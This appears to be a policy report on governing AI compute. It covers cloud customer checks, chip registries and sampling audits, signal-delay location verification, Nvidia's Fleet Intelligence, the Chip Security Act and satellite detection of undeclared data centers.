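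Officials would then have to add up each user's chip-hours across providers, which is possible only if every provider records the same identifier, such as a tax number. Egan and Heim suggest that providers could share information directly, perhaps with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. They warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. A government office could add up the chip-hours without raising the antitrust problem, but it would hold a sensitive record of who was training what.

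Heim and colleagues propose that providers also monitor how fast a customer uses compute. A customer with 1,024 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in about 286 days, so its provider has a reason to ask questions even if the contract lasts only six months. If the checks applied to anyone with enough chips to reach 10^25 FLOP within a year, they would start at about 800 H100s. That is close to the remote access rule's threshold of 758, and a developer could avoid the checks the same way it could avoid that rule, by dividing its chips among several providers.

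### The sublet block under these rules

A start-up rented 1,024 H100s in October 2025 and sublet them to another company through a broker the following March. Each company had them for six months, enough for about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the operator checks only the start-up, it will attribute both companies' use to it. The start-up's account will pass 10^25 FLOP in mid-July, and the operator will ask it about a training run of that size, which neither company has carried out.

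If the developer then continued its run on a second sublease of the same size with another operator, its combined use would pass the threshold. But its use at each operator would have passed only the 50 percent warning level, not the 80 percent one.

| What officials want to know | The operator checks only the start-up | The developer must also be disclosed | Officials also combine totals across operators |
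|---|---|---|---|
| Who is using the chips? | Unknown after March | Known, if the disclosure is true | Known, if the disclosure is true |
| Who owns the developer? | Unknown | Declared owners known | Declared owners known, and officials can link subsidiaries of one parent |
| How much compute could it have used? | Attributed to the wrong company | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP at this operator | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at both |
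| Was it training one large model? | Unknown | Officials can ask, and usage data may help | Officials can ask about both periods together |

Combined totals would give officials a reason to ask for the developer's logs, but they wouldn't prove that the developer had trained a single model above the threshold. The operators' records of data traffic might help, since a large upload at the start of the second sublease could be a partly trained model. But it could just as easily be training data.

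### Privacy and the cost to providers

Customers may object that usage data reveals their plans even if nobody reads their code. A competitor can infer from a sudden jump in chip-hours that a new model is coming, and several large cloud companies develop models themselves. But a provider already has most of this information because it has to bill the customer. The new risk comes from combining records from many providers and collecting the home addresses of beneficial owners. Officials could reduce this risk by leaving detailed records with the provider and asking only for a name, an identifier and a total, unless they suspect a violation.

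Providers would also have reasons not to examine their customers closely. A large customer may bring in tens of millions of dollars, and a provider that asks awkward questions could lose that customer to a competitor that doesn't. Heim and colleagues are especially concerned about providers with financial ties to a developer, as Microsoft has with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, because the provider also benefits if the developer advances quickly. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licenses for providers. The law would also have to punish providers that should have known about a problem, since otherwise they could avoid punishment by not asking.

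In 2023 Egan and Heim expected the costs to fall mainly on large companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which could easily afford them. Smaller neoclouds and marketplaces now rent out substantial clusters too, but a high threshold would still exempt many of them from full checks. A company with 500 H100s could supply only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, even if it rented them all to one customer. However, combined totals will miss work split among small providers unless those providers also report basic usage figures. Their bills already include these figures, but some providers would have to start verifying tax numbers and other identifiers.

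### What banks have learned

From 1972, US banks had to report certain transactions, but regulators didn't enforce the rule and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, according to Egan and Heim. Customers also became more evasive, and some split their cash into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. The equivalent for compute would be splitting a training run by moving the partly trained model between subleases, and a law could likewise prohibit doing this to avoid a report.

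Shell companies have been harder to deal with. Egan and Heim hoped cloud providers would benefit from a US rule, due to start in January 2024, that required companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned them. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the rule no longer helps identify the owner of a domestic shell company like Hao Global. A provider can still ask for bank statements and investors' names, but it has to judge for itself whether they are genuine.

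Banks' customer checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. Cloud providers should need to spend far less, because banks watch millions of accounts while few cloud customers rent thousands of advanced chips. For a contract worth $20 million or more, a provider could afford to interview the owners and visit the office. This might expose a crude front company, though probably not a well-funded one with real staff.

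Customers who dislike the checks might move to providers in countries without them. Egan and Heim warn that this could weaken US cloud companies and leave officials knowing less than before. They propose an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that fall short. The United States could also withhold chips from countries that refuse to take part. That would limit the supply of new chips to providers in those countries, but the providers could still use chips they already own or buy from smugglers.

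## A registry of advanced chips

Customer checks can work only if officials know which companies rent out chips. A company that bought its servers from a dealer or a smuggler may not be on any list. Officials could find such companies through their hardware if they had a chip registry. This would be an official record of each advanced chip's identity, owner and location, which owners would update at every transfer.

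The idea of a chip registry is popular among people who design international AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for such agreements and found a registry of chip locations in seven. The eighth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), lists a global registry of compute supply among its measures.

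### From the factory to the scrapyard

Each chip needs a permanent identity. The manufacturer could enter a serial number in the registry before the chip leaves the factory. But anyone can copy a printed number, so Sastry and colleagues suggest adding a physical identifier during production. One candidate is a physically unclonable function, which identifies a chip by tiny manufacturing differences that a forger can't reproduce. How to do this cheaply without damaging the chip is an open question. Sastry and colleagues are less worried about factories secretly making unregistered "ghost chips", because advanced chips are hard to make. Inspectors could also compare a factory's purchases of materials with its declared output.

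Suppose Nvidia sells eight H100s to a server maker, which sells the server to a data center in Johor. The buyer and seller both confirm a registry entry for each sale, and the data center adds the address of its building. It makes another entry if it leases out the whole server or moves it to another site. Three years later it sells the server to a dealer, who becomes the registered owner.

Owners must also report chips that they lose or scrap. ChinaTalk's *how to enforce the chip ban* proposes that sellers notify BIS of these cases and of secondhand sales. The registry should require evidence, such as the broken chip, because an owner who had sold chips to a smuggler could claim to have scrapped them.

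Finally, inspectors pick chips from the registry and ask the registered owners to produce them. A front company could register its first purchase truthfully and then send the servers to China. But its name would stay in the registry, and it would have to explain the missing chips at the next audit.

### Three designs

The main proposals have different purposes. Fist and Grunewald proposed a registry in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) to help BIS enforce export controls. Sastry and colleagues describe a registry as one of several ways for governments to see who has computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would ban training runs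 above 10^24 FLOP.

| | CNAS | Sastry and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the registry | BIS | An international registry; no keeper named | A technical body created by the treaty, using registers from each country |
| Which chips count | Exported chips that are subject to US controls | New, cutting-edge chips for AI supercomputers | AI chips in clusters above the size limit, and new chips from fabrication onward |
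| Smallest holding | One chip, with a possible exemption for purchases of eight or fewer | None given | More than 16 H100e |
| Transfers and losses | Owners report resale, loss and destruction | Makers, sellers and resellers report transfers | Countries give 14 days' notice of a move and need approval; inspectors supervise destruction |
| Checks | Random samples of chips | Audits of the record | Inspections and continuous monitoring |

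The 2023 design covers only exported chips, a gap that later smuggling cases exposed. It would have missed Alan Hao Hsu's purchases from Lenovo, which were supposedly domestic. To catch a buyer like Hsu, BIS would also have to register domestic sales, which would cover far more chips and might require new legal authority.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100e partly because training on so few chips is slow. Using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the treaty would require approval, and two years to perform 10^24. In 2025 that many H100s cost around $500,000, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. Enforcing existing laws doesn't require such a low limit. Using 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 50 years to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

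A registry for today's laws could therefore start at a few hundred H100s per owner. But an owner could stay below any limit by splitting a large stock among subsidiaries. If the registry listed every chip and each subsidiary's parent company, officials could add up the chips held across a parent's subsidiaries.

### Chips that are already sold

A registry that covered only newly made chips would leave out millions already in use. In 2023 CNAS estimated that about 1 million controlled chips had been exported. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI data, report 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. The two figures cover different sets of chips, but the number that would go unregistered has clearly grown.

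Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming individual owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the 20.2 million units "chips", but they are probably H100-equivalents (H100e). If the 660,000 smuggled H100e in Epoch AI's estimate were about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, the world total was around 22 million H100e, which is close to 20.2 million. The difference matters because a registry has to list physical chips. At Epoch AI's rate of 2.5 H100e per B200, a million missing H100e could be only 400,000 B200s.

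The same estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100e, since smuggled chips made up roughly a third of its compute. That is well above the 1.12 million in the ownership data. The two figures may cover different dates, but some of the chips without a known owner could have been smuggled.

A registry would also need to record where the chips are, as well as who owns them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and has identified the buildings that house just 15 percent of the 20.2 million. Companies' own asset lists would fill much of this gap, and most large owners would have little reason to hide them.

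Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to submit their first registers, including serial numbers where available, and require updates at least every 90 days. Officials would check each owner's declaration against several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Clusters above 10,000 H100e come first, on day one, followed by those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Scher and colleagues expect the smallest clusters to take up to two years, so the 120-day deadline in their draft looks optimistic.

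Owners of old chips need a reason to register them. Scher and colleagues suggest cheap electricity for those who move their chips to monitored sites, and payment for broken chips that might otherwise be repaired in secret. Manufacturers could also make registration a condition of repairs and warranty service. These incentives would do little to persuade a smuggler's customer in China, whom Nvidia already refuses to serve. Still, AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so even a registry limited to new chips would eventually cover most of the chips in use.

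### How many chips to check

Inspectors can learn a lot about an owner by checking a small random sample. If a share *f* of the registered chips is missing, each chip they pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of being there. The chance that all *n* chips in the sample are there is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so:

probability of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Share of chips missing | 10 checks | 100 checks | 500 checks |
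|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 37% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The bottom row matches the shortfall reported at Megaspeed, about 50,000 of 136,000 chips. If those chips had left, ten random checks would almost certainly have found at least one missing. If they were in storage, a registry would have recorded where, and inspectors could have checked.

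CNAS used the same formula to design a worldwide program. If 10,000 chips were missing from a stock of 1 million, about 230 checks would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Repeating this every six months would take around 460 checks a year. If the stock were 20 million chips, with the same number missing, each six-month round would need about 4,600 checks. If only 3,250 of the 20 million were missing, enough for a 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP, each round would need about 14,200.

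A worldwide sample is therefore good at detecting very large smuggling operations but inefficient at finding one stolen cluster. Inspectors could do better by sampling each large owner separately. If a company with 10,000 registered chips had lost 3,250 of them, ten checks there would have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. CNAS also suggests checking risky buyers more often and trusted cloud companies less often.

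These probabilities hold only if the inspector chooses which chips to check. An owner allowed to choose will present only chips that are there, so even a thousand checks will not reveal that others are missing. The inspector must also leave the owner too little time to borrow chips from another site or bring them back from China.

Inspectors also have to authenticate each chip rather than rely on serial-number labels, which some of the replica servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried. Opening a random sample of those servers might have been enough to expose non-working copies. An inspector could also detect a replica by plugging in the chip and sending it a new challenge that requires a secret key stored only in the real one.

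To avoid sending inspectors everywhere, CNAS proposes that owners mail the selected chips to one of 30 US government offices around the world. Staff would check each chip's identity against the registry, look for tampering and return the chip within a day or two. CNAS assumes that an owner couldn't get a chip back from China before the deadline. That assumption is doubtful in Southeast Asia, because someone could fly from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur with a few chips in an afternoon. Mailing is also less practical for newer systems that build dozens of chips into one liquid-cooled rack. An unannounced visit would provide much better evidence about owners who are under suspicion.

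A failed check doesn't prove smuggling. If 1 percent of entries were out of date, 100 checks would find at least one discrepancy 63 percent of the time, even if every owner was honest. Broken chips will cause many such errors. CNAS estimates that about 5 percent of A100s in heavy use fail each year, based on Nvidia's specifications and an older supercomputer's failure record. At that rate, owners of 20 million chips would have a million failures a year to report. If a chip is missing, inspectors would need to check a larger sample before accusing anyone.

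### What nuclear inspections have achieved

The closest large-scale precedent is the accounting system for nuclear material. Countries declare how much uranium and plutonium each facility holds, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare the declarations with their own measurements. According to Scher and colleagues, the system covers more than 700 declared facilities and uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals on material and equipment.

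Inspectors have caught false declarations this way. In 1992 North Korea claimed to have separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. The audit didn't stop the weapons program, though. North Korea restricted inspectors' access, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Iraq's nuclear program shows the risk of relying on declarations. Inspectors regularly checked the country's declared nuclear material in the 1980s without discovering a large secret program to enrich uranium. They learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. A chip audit has the same weakness, because inspectors draw their sample from the registry and will never select a chip that isn't in it.

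In some ways chips are easier to audit than nuclear material. An inspector can count them and identify each one, whereas a plant that processes tons of uranium powder always has some measurement error. The number of large sites is also manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, many of which don't house AI chips. But by the same estimate, 10,000 to 30,000 data centers are above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to run about 100 H100s. Private companies also buy, sell and replace chips constantly, so a chip registry would need far more updates than a record of nuclear fuel.

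### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia's plan to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use would give officials some of the information a registry would contain. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the plan on November 12, 2026. Companies planning new data centers would also have to name the operator and location, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Johari later clarified that the disclosure requirement would apply only to GPUs subject to US export controls. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the government expects to introduce a data center bill in parliament in 2027, so the rules could still change.

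Malaysian officials have little information about who imports AI chips. Companies don't need a license to import them, although since July 2025 they have needed a permit to send US ones out of the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. On November 13 the trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether any imported chips had been re-exported. On December 1 Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked the United States for a list of buyers to help create a registry, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports.

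A buyer list would help, but it wouldn't show which chips are still in Malaysia. Johari has said some companies rented data center space, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). He has not said whether operators must report models and serial numbers, or whether officials will inspect the sites. Without serial numbers, an operator that had sold its newest chips could pass an inspection by showing the same number of cheaper ones. Only 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects are operating, so officials could reasonably visit all 55.

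Power records would help expose large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. Officials would have reason to question an operator that declared that many chips but used only 1 megawatt. But if it used 8 megawatts, they couldn't tell whether 2,000 chips were missing or idle. Tom's Hardware, quoted by The Vanguard USA, therefore calls it "virtually impossible" to count chips from power use alone.

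The United States also now collects some of the data a registry would need, through the licenses and monthly reports that the remote access rule requires. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) had recommended that BIS adopt a full registry with random inspections. If BIS recorded serial numbers and shared them with Malaysia, the two governments could check whether chips were still with their declared buyers. They would still need older sales records from Nvidia and the server makers, because most of Malaysia's chips arrived before the rule.

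### Costs, secrecy and absent countries

The direct cost to the government would be small compared with the value of the chips. CNAS estimated it at about $10.9 million a year for a program with 500 inspections. The 33 staff would account for $9.9 million of that, and each inspection would cost $200. For 1 million chips, that is about $11 per chip a year, whereas Hsu paid about $22,500 for each H100. A pilot using existing BIS inspectors might cost less than $1 million.

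These are 2023 estimates for one agency, and they leave out the owners' costs. A large cloud company already keeps an inventory and could probably send updates automatically, but a university with 20 chips might have to send them by hand. Taking chips out for inspection should be a minor nuisance, since CNAS proposes checking only one chip in 2,000 each year, about a hundredth of the number it expects to fail.

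Confidentiality is a more serious problem. A complete registry would show where every major developer keeps its chips and how many it has, which competitors and foreign spies would want to know. Many Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also require the United States and China to show each other this information. Owners could submit encrypted entries and decrypt only those that inspectors select, but officials would not know a company's total holdings unless the company also reported them.

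Sastry and colleagues also worry that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse the records. They suggest covering only certain chips or large volumes, so that the registry contains little information about individuals. Governments already track other valuable transactions, such as large cash payments, in this way.

A registry could help honest dealers in used chips, because buyers could confirm that the seller was the registered owner and that nobody had reported the chips stolen or diverted. The registry would also slow sales, and owners with missing paperwork might have to accept lower prices. Some would then be tempted to sell outside the registry, especially to customers who didn't care about warranties. Holding the registered owner responsible for a chip until the buyer confirmed the sale would deter this more than a short deadline for updates.

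Countries that stay out would limit an international registry. Scher and colleagues propose that members normally be barred from selling AI chips to these countries, which would give them a strong reason to join if members control most of the supply. Members could plausibly do so while TSMC makes most advanced chips, but this becomes less likely as China expands its own production. Without China, a registry could still identify a smuggled chip's last known owner outside the country, but inspectors would have no right to examine the chip in Shenzhen.

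Even a perfect registry would record who owns each chip and where it is, but not who uses it. When the start-up in the earlier example sublet its 1,024 H100s, every entry would have remained correct, because the chips' owner and address stayed the same. Officials would know which operator to ask about the new user, but they would still depend on that operator's customer checks.

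## Checking where chips are

A registry entry is only as accurate as the owner's last report. Location verification could reveal unreported moves, because the evidence comes from the chip or its server. Officials can also send inspectors, but they first have to know that a site exists.

### How signal delay limits distance

The best-known method uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, tests a chip in four steps:

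1. The landmark notes the time and sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which only the holder of that chip's key could have produced.
4. The landmark measures the time between challenge and reply, and calculates how far away the chip could be.

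distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. Light covers about 200,000 km a second in optical fiber. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2, or 1,000 km, away.

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run in a straight line and the network equipment and chip take time to respond. These delays make a chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply is much stronger evidence of its location than a slow one. Since radio signals travel faster than light in fiber, a cautious official might use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, which would raise the limit to 1,500 km.

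Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a round trip would take a signal at least 26 milliseconds through fiber and 17 even in a vacuum. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is therefore not in Shenzhen, but it could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. Several landmarks would narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. Ruling out a country is harder near its border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule China out.

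A delay check also can't show who owns a chip, who is using it or for what purpose. If a company in Beijing rented every chip in a data center in Johor, the chips would all still pass. The check helps most with diversion, where officials have lost track of the hardware itself.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites estimates that the necessary chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A rudimentary version already exists for the H100. But chips can reply only after an operator has installed and connected them, so the method can't follow them through shipping or storage. A chip that stops replying might be broken, switched off or in China, and officials would have to ask its owner for an explanation.

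The result is also only as reliable as the chip's key, the landmark and the timing. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a capable adversary could interfere with the network or take over a landmark. To make this harder, they recommend placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and keeping a registry of where each chip should be.

### Methods that could be ready within a year

Avellar, an independent researcher, and Grunewald looked for methods that the US government could introduce in about a year to check compliance with export controls. Six of their ten methods concern chip location.

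| Method | Readiness | Rated effectiveness | Cost and burden | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Similar checks exist | Low | Software could do much of the review | Forged papers; private resales |
| Visiting the site | In use | High | Expensive, with heavy demands on staff | Staged equipment |
| Fixed video cameras | Similar systems exist | Medium | Cheaper than visits once installed | Faked video |
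| Live video tours directed by an auditor | Similar systems exist | Medium | Cheaper than visits, but takes up the operator's time | Faked video |
| Asking owners to send in random chips | New | High | Secure storage and trained staff at US offices abroad | Needs a registry; swapped or copied labels |
| Signal delay | New | High | Under $1 million for chip software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | No coverage before installation; manipulated timing |

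The effectiveness ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgments, not experimental results. A high rating means that even a well-funded group with state support would find the method difficult to evade. The ratings seem generous, because return requests and delay checks have no track record in export enforcement, and inspectors who visited a site in the Super Micro case allegedly saw replicas. The ratings are probably best read as estimates of what each method could achieve if officials carried it out well.

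Owners would have little trouble sending in a few chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. That rate is less than a tenth of the failure rate CNAS assumed when it designed its registry, but about nine times the share of chips CNAS would recall each year.

Officials could save money by running delay checks continuously, asking for a video tour when a result looked wrong, and visiting only the most suspicious sites. Private auditors could do much of this work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

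The remaining four methods deal with buyers and users. Avellar and Grunewald give a medium rating to closer customer checks and to audits of those checks. They give a low rating to comparing a customer's stated purpose with its usual business, because a front company can claim a suitable business. They also propose that cloud companies calculate how much compute they have supplied to each customer and report it twice a year. These reports would cover some of what a location check leaves out, though a customer could still divide its work among providers that don't share information.

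### Nvidia's fleet software

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced optional software that let data center operators monitor their chips, including their location. TechSpot's *Nvidia new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs* explains that operators installed a program on their own systems, which sent data to a central dashboard. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could identify the country a chip was in, but did not confirm whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia was developing a location check based on communication delays with its own servers.

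The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia says the program only reads data and can't change an operator's settings, and has published the code so that customers can see what the program collects. The service also runs a daily check that works only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100 or H200. The chip signs a description of its configuration, and Nvidia compares this with the expected configuration. A non-working replica couldn't pass this check.

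On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the Fleet Intelligence system. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that this would let them prove to US auditors which chips they had and where the chips were. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system estimates location from server data and communication delays. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

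Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence already monitored more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report worldwide, or somewhat more if their figure is in H100 equivalents. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not announced a deadline or explained exactly how it will verify locations during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalties for companies that refuse.

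No one appears to have published a trial of how accurately the software locates chips or how often it detects that one has moved. The number of monitored chips doesn't measure either. A dishonest operator might also install the software only on the chips it planned to keep. Nvidia could catch this by comparing the chips sending reports with the chips it sold.

Honest customers may accept the software if it speeds up their license applications. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt it for that reason. He was more worried that the new US export rules would delay sales to customers who had already passed careful checks.

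### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make location checks a legal requirement. The Chip Security Act began with a Senate bill from Republican Tom Cotton and a House bill introduced on May 15, 2025 by Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reports that the original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before their export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. An August 2025 version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), extended the deadline to a year.

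The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that it would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, a small fraction of the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS for a single year.

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By November the Senate's version included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package. The act was then likely to become law,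 but Congress still had to pass the package.

The Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The department would study further safeguards.

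Companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips, according to Infobae, which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that signals were the cheapest of the three. Letting companies choose makes the act easier to comply with but could make it much weaker. A sworn statement that a server is still in Thailand is little better than the end-user statements that smugglers have allegedly falsified. The act's effect will therefore depend on which evidence the department accepts.

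Another limit is that the duty starts only when someone exports or transfers a chip. Under the original text, servers already in Malaysia wouldn't be covered until they next changed hands. The act wouldn't directly cover purchases inside the United States, such as Alan Hao Hsu's, although Nvidia might find it simpler to build the same technology into every chip.

### Fears of a remote off switch

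Nvidia has objected most strongly to technology that could disable a chip remotely. In August 2025, in response to suggestions that exported chips should have this feature, it said that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that hackers could find and exploit any backdoor, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports. Such an attack would harm legitimate users, such as hospitals and banks, as well as smugglers.

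Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible backdoors, according to Vietnam Star. Their concern about tracking is understandable because a foreign government could use it to map China's computing capacity. A tracking requirement could also give Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic chips.

This objection applies only partly to the Chip Security Act, which would let officials find a chip but not switch it off. A delay check needs only a short message and a signature, and operators could inspect the software that sends the message, as they can with Fleet Intelligence. The check would still add a component that outsiders could attack, so independent security tests would be worth requiring before millions of chips used it.

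Foster's own plans weaken this answer. Infobae reports that he told MIT Technology Review he would propose a stricter bill next year, which would require an advanced chip to verify its license before connecting. A government that could refuse or withdraw the license would then have something close to an off switch. Customers therefore have some reason to worry that location checks will lead to remote control, even if the present act doesn't allow it.

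People also disagree about whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible, but doesn't establish that tracking would catch someone trying to evade it.

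Nvidia has also questioned the need for the act. In October it described diversion as insignificant compared with the capacity China already had. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate puts smuggled chips at about a fifth of that capacity.

The bill's sponsors argue that better tracking could help American companies sell more chips abroad. If the United States could check that servers stayed in Malaysia or Indonesia, it would have less reason to restrict sales there. Some companies have made the same argument in a letter supporting the bill, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Others in the industry fear that foreign customers will avoid chips that report their location. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on whether buyers can get comparable chips elsewhere.

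### Inspecting a known site

Before visiting a site, inspectors need to know which chips should be there. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the operator send its export license, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the server racks and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The names matter because a defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

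On site, the inspectors authenticate a random sample of chips and compare the results with the operator's inventory and US export records.

BIS's own records are a poor basis for this comparison because they show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it still has. BIS required inventory logs from foreign data centers in its streamlined authorization program, but it abolished the program in November 2026. Even without a full list, inspectors have good reason to ask where the other servers are if a company has bought 10,000 and its only building has room for 1,000.

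Video inspections are cheaper, but the operator controls what is in front of the camera, and software can now produce convincing fake footage in real time. An auditor can make deception harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking an employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Fixed cameras can film one another to reveal tampering. Neither measure helps if the operator has not declared the building.

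### Looking for undeclared data centers

An AI data center uses a lot of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. Analysts can look for its cooling equipment in satellite images, and power companies can look for customers who use large amounts of electricity day and night. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these clues change as a site gets smaller. The right-hand column of the table adds how long each site would take to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, if its chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed.

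| Site size and power | What satellites might see | Who else uses power this way | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e, 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building | Cryptocurrency mines, factories, large hospitals | About 1 month |
| 1,000 H100e, 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses | Nearly 10 months |
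| 100 H100e, 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-meter container | Many ordinary businesses | About 8 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody is hiding them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They reason mostly from equipment designs and building surveys. In the United States, for example, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A 10,000 H100e site can fit in about 2,000 square meters, so a row of cooling towers beside it would stand out.

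The only test results Koopmanschap and Barten report come from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers. It identified every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish at what size detection fails, and they note that intelligence agencies may be able to do better than public researchers. A count of correctly identified data centers also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings a classifier would wrongly flag, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country.

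A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need a cluster well above the tested limit, but satellites could easily miss the 4-megawatt cluster needed for 10^25 FLOP. They could also miss a slower 10^26 FLOP run, because a developer with just under 10,000 H100s, which is below the limit, could finish one in about ten months.

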